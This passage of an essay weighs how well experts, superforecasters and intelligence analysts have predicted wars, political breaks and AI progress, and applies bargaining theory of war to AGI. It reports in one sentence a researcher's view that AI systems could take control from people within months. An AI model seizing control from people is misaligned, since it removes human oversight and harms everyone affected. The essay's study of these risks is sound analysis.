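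The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) argues, in reply to the study, that wars are inherently hard to predict, from how they begin to how they end. One surprising result cannot prove that a forecast was unreasonable. If Russian troops had held the airport they seized outside Kyiv on the first day, the war might have gone differently. This argument is a better defence of forecasters who thought a quick Russian victory likely than of those who were sure of it, and Cohen and O'Brien object to the certainty as much as to the mistake.

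### What drones did to the risk of war

Drones have changed the fighting in Ukraine more than most specialists predicted, but there is little evidence that they affected whether the war began. When Russia's leaders decided to invade, neither army had small attack drones in large numbers. Russia's leaders seem to have expected a short campaign against a weak opponent, as did many Western analysts. If they had known what drones would do to an advancing army by 2025, they would have had a strong reason not to invade.

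Drones may have contributed to Russia's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022. In October 2021 Ukraine used a TB2 drone in combat for the first time, against a separatist gun in the Donbas region, and the Kremlin complained that such weapons could destabilise the situation. Russian leaders may have seen the drones as a sign that Ukraine was growing stronger and that waiting would leave Russia worse off. But Russia had already massed troops on Ukraine's border that spring, and it had many other reasons for hostility, including Ukraine's ties with NATO.

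Before the war, some scholars feared that drones would make states more willing to fight because they put fewer soldiers at risk. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) set out to test this idea. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued that a state using drones might lose so few lives and spend so little money that it could "keep shooting forever". Drones have helped both armies keep fighting into a fifth year, but not by sparing soldiers. According to figures from Euromaidan Press, about 400,000 Russians have been killed or wounded in each year that drones have dominated the battlefield.

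## Scored predictions of technological progress

Researchers have checked large collections of forecasts, both dull and memorable, against what happened. They have done this for military technology and, more often, for AI. They have mostly scored predictions of when a technology would arrive or how well it would perform by a certain date.

### Military technology

In the 1990s several writers described the weapons they expected by 2020. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 predictions from five sources: a think tank report, a magazine article, papers from an Army study, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four judging each. The average grade was 0.76.

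Predictions about sensors, communications and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap. About 80% were correct in computing and communications, but fewer than half were correct in other fields. One explanation is that computers were already getting cheaper and better along a steady trend in 1967. These results do not fit the suspicion that people who study war are weakest on computers.

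The standard was lenient, however. A prediction counted as true if a system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. Kott and Perconti report that another study found that only 14% of technology forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded, but its test was much stricter because the event had to happen close to the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would have had to come true between 2014 and 2026.

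Kott and Perconti deliberately did not assess whether armed forces had adopted a technology or what effect it had in battle. They also excluded nuclear weapons, strategic questions, and any new technology that nobody had predicted. A forecaster who correctly predicted twenty minor improvements but missed a weapon that decided the next war would therefore have scored 100%. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this problem and call a failure to predict a technology just as serious as a false prediction.

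The list included at least one important technology, swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets. Three of the five sources, all from people who worked on defence, predicted these swarms more than a decade before Scharre's 2014 report on them.

O'Hanlon, whose book supplied more of the predictions than any other source, also graded himself. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) revisited the 1990s debate over whether a revolution in warfare was imminent. He had expected 19 categories of technology, including many sensors and the main components of ships, aircraft and ground vehicles, to improve only modestly or moderately. In a companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) judged that he had been mostly right, with errors in both directions, and that none of the 26 areas outside robotics had seen revolutionary change. But robotics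 includes drones, which mattered in the war after Russia invaded Ukraine four years later, so a forecaster who rightly expects gradual progress in almost every field can still leave an army unprepared.

### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where a technology jumped ahead of its earlier trend. It measured each jump by how many years the trend would have needed to make the same progress. For example, if the engine power of new cars had been growing by 2% a year and then doubled in one year, the jump would count as about 35 years of progress.

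*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and AI Impacts (2015) counts another 53 that were smaller or less certain. The researchers were looking for jumps and offered rewards to people who suggested them, so the share of all technologies that jump by a century is probably far lower than the roughly one in four these counts might imply.

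Nuclear weapons are among the clearest cases of a discontinuity, but only on some measures. In explosive power per kilogram, they were an advance equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress. But according to a summary of AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, early nuclear weapons did not provide significantly more explosive power per dollar than TNT. An analyst who tracked only the price of explosive power would have noticed nothing unusual in 1945. Planners who treated the bomb as a larger version of existing bombs had a point about cost, but they missed what it meant for one aircraft to carry so much power. Anyone who claims that AI will or won't bring a discontinuity therefore has to specify the measure.

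### Forecasts of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results that occurred, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

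| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

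The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on all four questions, although the experts gave each result a probability below 50%. Their probability for each result was two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, the four results together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts. But the rapid improvement of language models affected all four, so the combined evidence is closer to that of a single question.

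The experts' advantage in AI may also come partly from enthusiasm for their own subject. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tons that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI.

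Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the combined forecasts still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. This gives some support to specialists who reason from the past, though a rule of "no change" will always seem accurate until an abrupt change occurs.

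The Institute also compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, and found almost no correlation. On this evidence, someone who foresaw the Olympiad result is not a better guide to the risk of catastrophe. The results also do not show how security specialists would have done on the AI questions, because the Institute compared experts in the relevant field with generalists.

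An earlier tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had more mixed results. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions about AI. Forecasters had underestimated scores on standard tests but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Overall, their forecasts were not biased in either direction and only narrowly beat chance. One interpretation is that AI was improving faster on tests than it was spreading through the world. Prieto has doubts about this, because some of the questions, such as one about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, had little to do with AI progress.

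Since then, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared many forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, since what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September.

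Forecasters were furthest off on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

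Forecasters underestimated some developments but not others. Most correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment and economic output by now, as Todd notes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for 2025. Respondents expected AI to score 88% on a test of repairing software, when the actual score was 81%, but they expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did.

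Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and that the superforecasters' views had moved further. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it arrived by then. Superforecasters, who had previously been more sceptical, expected it in 2047. Both groups also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. METR had already measured just over three hours before the survey closed in May.

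The national security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expected AGI in 2032, about 18 years earlier than the panel's AI experts did. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The dates are therefore not directly comparable, but they don't support the idea that people in security always expect AGI later than people in AI do.

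### The AI-focused analysts' own record

Few AI-focused analysts have made predictions as detailed as those in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed ten months ahead would take about fifteen. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

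Outsiders have reached fairly similar conclusions to the authors, who may have graded themselves generously. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track by April, and another 9 as not yet testable. FutureSearch (2026), a group of forecasters who had studied the scenario in 2025 and expected slower progress, found after a year that many of its predictions were "scarily close" to reality. This is a good early record for a scenario that many people thought far-fetched.

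In November 2026, even Lifland, Halstead and colleagues found that they had been too cautious (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR estimated that month that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In August, the most aggressive of the forecasters' own models had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large. METR would not have been surprised, however, by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues now think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

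Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, soon brought the news to military readers on the website Defense One. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that people are updating too quickly, because METR's evidence is about automating AI research and AI might still lack the data it needs to become superhuman in other fields. It is too early to score these forecasts.

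*AI 2027* has a weaker record on politics. In the scenario, China's leaders start taking AI seriously by mid-2026, merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a high priority. In August Lifland and colleagues called this part "more of a miss", adding that they were not China experts. Their largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although they suspect that they chose a poor measure. The scenario was more accurate on the technical side of the competition with China. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind the leading American company's, and the actual gap was about seven.

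*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Aschenbrenner's essay. It rates one of his eight main predictions as wrong and three as on track: AI's performance on knowledge work, the growth of computing and algorithms, and the scale of investment. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind, leaving the United States with a durable lead. In mid-2026 the best of them were only three to six months behind. This matters for his argument about war because a rival that can download a nearly equal model within months has less reason to fear permanent inferiority. One reader replied that the gap was still large enough to keep an arms race urgent.

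It is also unclear whether the predicted arms race between the United States and China has begun. For *How did Leopold do*, Harris (2026) had the AI model Claude check the essay's predictions in March 2026. A reader objected that competition between the two countries was central to the essay and that there was no sign of a race. Harris agreed that the evaluation had given this too little attention and added a section on it. Another reader thought Chinese companies had become more competitive since 2024, but saw little evidence of an all-out national effort.

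These political predictions are too few to show that AI-focused analysts are generally bad at politics, but they do show that a good record on AI progress does not guarantee a good one on what governments will do. The scorecard's author also warns that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which favours claims about numbers over claims about strategy. Aschenbrenner's most important claim about war, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive advantage, is still ungraded because he expects that to happen in the 2030s.

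## Scored predictions of political events and sudden breaks

Aschenbrenner's predictions about governments are too few and too recent to test anyone's political judgement. But researchers have scored hundreds of thousands of other predictions about politics, many of them by specialists. In the best-known study of political experts, the experts overestimated the probability of change. If specialists tend to miss sudden breaks, we would expect them to underestimate it, and to give it a lower probability than other people do.

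### How to score a probability

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 75% chance and the candidate wins, the score is (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625. If the candidate loses, it is 0.75², or 0.5625. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. A single score means little because a candidate with a 75% chance will still lose one time in four, so researchers average the scores over many questions.

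The average reflects two skills, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters have good calibration if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They have good discrimination if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

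The average score also depends on the questions. It equals b(1 − b), minus a term for discrimination, plus a term for poor calibration, where b is the share of events that happened. In the rainy town b is 0.3, so the person who always says 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, someone who always says 1% scores about 0.01 without knowing any more about the weather. Similarly, a forecaster who worked in a quiet period may look more skilled than they are. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warn in *Judging political judgment* that comparing scores from different studies is risky for this reason.

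### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the mid-1980s and published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, he analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. In *Expert Political judgment*, a short summary of the earlier book, Collins describes a typical question with three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts did barely better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance.

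The experts were also overconfident. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance of happening happened anyway. Some of these may have been the kind of sudden break that AI-focused analysts accuse specialists of missing.

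On average, however, the experts gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*. People forecasting in their own field did this more than "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for professionals forecasting outside theirs. The changes were often modest, such as a party losing seats or an economy slowing, so the finding does not show that specialists overrate revolutions or great-power wars. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they habitually expect things to stay the same.

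Tetlock also compared the experts with mechanical rules, and the results give the critics some support. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that rules assuming events would keep happening as often as in the recent past did worse than random guessing. A rule that used the frequencies of the forecast period itself, which nobody could have known in advance, did as well as the experts. This suggests that the frequencies had changed and that recent base rates were a poor guide.

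The best methods were also mechanical. Statistical models that predicted a quantity from its own recent values and those of related quantities explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best human forecasters explained about 20%. Someone who distrusted simple base rates would have done better with such a model than with a bold expert.

### Officials who say they are 90% sure

Tetlock's experts answered anonymously and had little to lose, so working officials might be more careful. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were attending courses at four institutions, including the US National War College, and almost three-quarters were serving in the military. They made 63,130 judgements about statements such as "NATO's members spend more money on defense than the rest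 of the world combined".

When officials called a statement 90% likely, it was true only 57% or 58% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cost them more accuracy than this knowledge gained them. Reading for two minutes about the overconfidence of earlier participants helped, and officials who did so scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not.

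Friedman also found a bias toward false positives, meaning that officials tended to believe statements that were false. In some surveys, half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110%. One explanation is that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Friedman thinks this may help explain why foreign-policy analysts overrate change, as Tetlock found, and why they exaggerate threats.

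This counts only weakly against the claim that specialists underestimate the risk of war. The bias is towards whatever the question proposes, so an official might give too high a number when asked for the chance of a war with China, but also when asked for the chance that peace will last. The bias does not raise estimates of a break that nobody thinks to ask about. Officials also underestimated things they considered unlikely, since the statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Only 2,546 of the judgements were forecasts, and the rest concerned present facts. Overconfidence and false positives were both more pronounced in the forecasts, although those questions may have been harder.

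Friedman compares the officials with two other groups. The table shows how often each group was right when it called something 80% or 95% likely.

| Group | Right when 80% sure | Right when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project | 75% | 85% |
| National security officials | 55% | 62% |
| Members of the public on a paid survey website | 55% | 55% |

The members of the public took the same survey as one class of officials and did about as badly. The volunteers did much better, but they answered different questions and put more effort into them.

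### Volunteers and intelligence analysts

Tetlock and Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, one of five university groups that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the questions came from the daily concerns of intelligence analysts, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports on the first two years, when 743 volunteers made over 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Forecasters who did well at first usually continued to do well. Training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy. The tournament identified the first superforecasters.

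Tetlock and Mellers cite a newspaper report that the project's methods produced more accurate forecasts than the intelligence agencies did, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the agencies' forecasts are mostly secret. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their own accuracy either.

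*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa and made the forecasts in their ordinary work between March 2005 and December 2011. They had recorded a number for each phrase they used, such as 90% for "almost certain". Their average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of their forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Unlike Tetlock's experts, they were slightly underconfident. Mandel and Barnes think this is partly because analysts have to defend their judgements to managers and other sceptical readers.

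Tetlock and Mellers welcomed the study but suspected that many of the questions were easy. The analysts had scored almost perfectly on more than half of them, and 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, whereas Tetlock's experts had often predicted events five or more years away. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined 2,013 forecasts and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results. The analysts did as well on the key judgements highlighted in their reports as on the others. Still, writing in Policy Options, Mandel was sceptical of anyone who used the study to declare a clear victory for the intelligence community.

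Other agencies have done less well. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 American intelligence judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons. The judgements were quite overconfident at first, consistent with the CIA's poor early predictions of the Soviet bomb, but they improved over time.

### Three breaks

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, the Arab uprisings of 2011 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 surprised many longtime experts on the countries involved. Each event ended a pattern that specialists had relied on, though none was mainly a technological shock.

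Some people who knew the Soviet Union well had imagined its collapse. In 1947 the diplomat George Kennan wrote that the Soviet Union might turn overnight from one of the strongest countries into one of the weakest if the Communist Party lost its unity. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He expected a war with China to break it up, but it broke up in 1991 without one.

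In April 1991, the CIA's Soviet analysts warned that hardliners were preparing to restore control by force, and doubted that this would work for long. The hardliners attempted a coup in August and failed, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the year. The warning was useful, but it came only a few months ahead, and Western governments had been planning for decades around a Soviet Union that would last. According to The American Prospect (2011), specialists on the region asked themselves afterward why they had not seen the change coming, and scholars of the Arab world did the same twenty years later.

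The failure to foresee the Arab uprisings comes closest to the mistake that AI-focused analysts describe. The political scientist Gregory Gause had argued in 2005 that Washington's authoritarian allies in the region were stable bets. In *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* (2011), he called himself "spectacularly wrong". He and his colleagues had concentrated on explaining why the region's rulers had survived for decades while dictatorships fell in Latin America, eastern Europe and elsewhere.

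Scholars assumed that Arab armies would stay loyal to their rulers. They had studied these armies closely in the 1950s and 1960s, when officers often seized power, but lost interest once the regimes became stable. In 2011 the Egyptian and Tunisian armies sided with the protesters, and both presidents fell. Scholars had also overestimated how much political support economic reform would win for the rulers, and thought that the sense of a common Arab identity had faded.

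Others thought Gause was too hard on his profession. Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab uprisings* points to a substantial literature on protest, local politics and new media in the region, which most graduate students would have come across. *Unrest in the Arab World* concedes that nobody predicted the timing or form of the uprisings, but notes that many scholars rightly doubted that the rulers of Syria and Libya would go as smoothly as those of Egypt and Tunisia. Gause wrote in 2011 that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would probably keep power if the country's minorities stood by him. Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Specialists failed to predict the start of the uprisings, but their knowledge of each country was useful once the uprisings had begun.

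Statistical models, which have no career stake in a theory, had similar trouble. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a highly accurate model of political instability. Its most important warning sign was a partly democratic government in a country divided into hostile factions. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on different periods. The model was most accurate for 1995 to 2004, the years Goldstone's team had used to check it, and relatively poor for more recent years.

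Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline, although they were an obvious candidate because they happened in autocracies rather than partial democracies. The researchers found similar problems in attempts to predict nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. This is good evidence for the critics' general point that a structural break can make a sound estimate obsolete. It does not show that technology caused the break, and these models predict unrest and conflict in general, not great-power war.

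Before Russia invaded Ukraine, American and British intelligence warned publicly that it was preparing to attack. French and German intelligence could see the same troops on the border but were more doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia enormous harm and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the harm, but like Jan Bloch in 1898, they inferred that a government would not start a war that would hurt it so badly.

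The Americans apparently had better information about Russian plans, so their success is little evidence that they were better at estimating how often wars happen. They also misjudged the war itself, greatly overrating Russia's army. But an agency with good sources can detect preparations for war even when history suggests that war is unlikely. Such sources might also help in a crisis over AI if the attacker had to make visible preparations, though sabotage or a cyberattack might not require any.

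### Why tournaments say little about rare breaks

Superforecasters have no tournament record on the Soviet collapse or the fall of the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. The Soviet Union had dissolved twenty years before IARPA's tournament, and both presidents had already fallen when it began. A tournament running during these events might not have revealed much, because mistakes about rare events have little effect on scores.

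Suppose a tournament asks many separate questions about possible breaks, each of which has a 2% chance of happening. Anna always answers 0%, and Ben always answers 2%.

- If the break happens, Anna scores 1 and Ben scores 0.98², or 0.9604. Ben does better by 0.0396.
- If it does not happen, Anna scores 0 and Ben scores 0.02², or 0.0004. Anna does better by 0.0004.

Ben is exactly right and Anna calls a real danger impossible, but his expected advantage per question is only 0.02 × 0.0396 − 0.98 × 0.0004 = 0.0004 points.

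Luck can easily hide such a small difference. Ben's advantage on any question is either 0.0396 or −0.0004. These values are 0.04 apart, so the standard deviation, which measures how much his advantage varies between questions, is 0.04 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.0056. Over n independent questions, the standard error of his average advantage, meaning its typical error due to luck, is 0.0056/√n. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. Ben's average advantage of 0.0004 reaches that threshold when 0.0004 = 2 × 0.0056/√n, so √n is 28 and n is 784.

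The tournament would therefore need about 780 independent questions, with about 16 breaks among them. The first two years of IARPA's tournament covered 199 events of all kinds. Real questions are also rarely independent, because an uprising in Tunisia makes one in Egypt more likely. Anna may well win a short tournament, since there is an even chance that 34 questions will pass without a break.

Smaller mistakes are even harder to detect. If Anna answered 1% instead of 0%, she would be underestimating the danger by half, but it would take about 3,100 questions to show it. A different scoring rule would not help much. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, but distinguishing 1% from 2% would still take about 2,500 questions.

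The Canadian analysts covered the Middle East throughout 2011, but Mandel and Barnes do not report forecasts of the uprisings separately. If the analysts had made 20 such forecasts and got every one as wrong as possible, this would have worsened their average score by only about 0.013, and they would still have looked excellent. Tetlock and Mellers similarly remark that the most accurate analyst in a tournament might have been wrong only once and "missed World War III".

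Adjusting forecasts to improve their average score can make this problem worse. Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts' forecasts would have been better calibrated if they had been more extreme, for example with 90% changed to 100% and 10% to 0%. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Rounding such forecasts down to zero might improve the average score across many ordinary questions, but here it would remove the warning a government most needs. Mandel and Barnes advise caution about applying their adjustment elsewhere.

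The same arithmetic limits what the critics can show. Someone who gives events a 10% chance when the true chance is 2% will do badly in the long run, but one dramatic success can hide this for years. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a deadly clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. If it does not happen by the deadline, people who thought it likely can say that it nearly did, or that it still will. They will sometimes be right, but the score cannot distinguish those cases from the rest.

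### Specialists compared with other forecasters

The evidence suggests that forecasters in general miss breaks, not just specialists. Tetlock's specialists expected more change than professionals outside the field did, and Friedman's officials made much the same errors as the public. Statistical models also lost accuracy when conditions changed. None of these comparisons involved a technology as disruptive as advanced AI might be, so specialists could still be unusually bad at predicting that kind of break. The Arab uprisings show how this could happen, because experts decide what deserves study and can stop watching something that later becomes important.

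One of Tetlock's observations supports the critics more directly. He said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. This could explain how specialists can overrate change in next year's forecasts and still underrate what AI will do in twenty years. But he was describing people in general, and there is much less scored evidence for long-term forecasts.

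In Tetlock's study, how people thought mattered more than their experience or their access to secret information. He called people hedgehogs if they explained everything with one big idea, and foxes if they combined many smaller ideas. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, and worse inside their own field than outside it. They also expected more change than foxes did. When a forecast failed, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. A strategist who is certain that nuclear weapons will always prevent a great-power war might be a hedgehog, and so might an AI researcher who is certain that superintelligence will make every other consideration irrelevant.

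Tetlock also had experts imagine several detailed scenarios before making a forecast, a popular remedy for narrow thinking. The experts then judged the imagined events more likely, especially those involving change, and gave sets of alternatives probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Foxes were more susceptible than hedgehogs, and their forecasts became less accurate. Vivid scenarios of a war over AI might therefore lead open-minded specialists to raise their estimates whether or not the estimates had been too low.

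## How new technology can make war more or less likely in theory

One way to test a vivid scenario of war is to ask why the governments in it would fight instead of making a deal. War kills people and destroys property, so both sides could usually gain by agreeing beforehand to roughly the outcome that fighting would produce. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war. It does not rely on counting past crises. It also gives specialists a reason to take technology seriously, because a new weapon can ruin deals that would otherwise keep the peace.

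### Why a deal usually exists

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995), the standard account, shows that under very broad conditions there are settlements that two rational states would both prefer to a costly and risky fight.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple version, which we illustrate with our own numbers. Two countries, A and B, are dividing a territory. A has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war that would destroy 20% of its value. A therefore expects 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, from fighting, and B expects 32%. If A now holds only 30% of the territory, it has a reason to attack. But B can offer A 48% and keep 52%, which is 20 points more than B would get from war, because a deal preserves the 20% that war would destroy.

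A peaceful deal is still possible if A becomes much stronger. If a new weapon raises A's chance of winning to 90%, B has to offer A 72%, but it keeps 28% instead of the 8% it could expect from fighting. The weapon changes how the two sides divide what they are disputing, but it doesn't cause a war. Similarly, if AGI gave the United States a huge military advantage, China might have to concede more. To show that war is likely, an analyst also has to explain why the two countries could not agree on the concession.

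### Uncertainty and surprise attacks

New technology might make war more likely because one state, B, does not know how strong its rival, A, is. Suppose A has a secret weapon, and B thinks A's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. A strong A would accept no less than 64% of the territory, while a weak A would settle for 32%. If B offers 64%, it avoids war and keeps 36%. If B offers 32%, it keeps 68% when A is weak, but when A is strong it has to fight and can expect only 16%. The average is 42%, so B does better by making the low offer and accepting an even chance of war. If B had thought A's chance of winning was either 50% or 60%, it would have done better to make the higher offer and avoid war.

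A could try to prevent this war by revealing its strength. But a weak state has a reason to bluff, and a strong one may ruin a secret weapon by showing it to the enemy. AI could make the problem worse because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its forces, so both sides could expect to win.

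But better information does not always make war less likely. Powell argues that in the 1930s Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Sarah Kreps expects AGI to calm crises by helping leaders understand their rivals, but a leader who understood a rival perfectly might conclude that no agreement would last.

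Deals can also fail if attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose two equal countries would each have a 70% chance of winning if they struck first, and war would again destroy 20% of the territory's value. Each could expect 56% of the value from a surprise attack, and no division can give 56% to both. If striking first gave only a 60% chance of winning, each could expect 48%, so neither would gain by attacking if they split the territory equally. Powell stresses that even with a large first-strike advantage, some deal would leave both countries better off than war, but neither can trust the other to keep it.

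Other disputes are hard to settle because the thing in dispute makes its owner stronger, so a state that gives it up will be weaker when the next demand comes. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. AI may be turning the dispute over Taiwan into one of this kind, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

States may also go to war because keeping the peace costs too much. Suppose two states must each spend 15% of the value in dispute on weapons to deter the other. Together they lose 30%, so a war that destroyed 20% and permanently removed the threat might look like the smaller loss. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war, and a long arms race in AI could create these conditions.

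Technology can also make deals easier. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements, allow countries to make binding commitments, and produce so much wealth that scarcity causes fewer conflicts.

### When a declining state will fight

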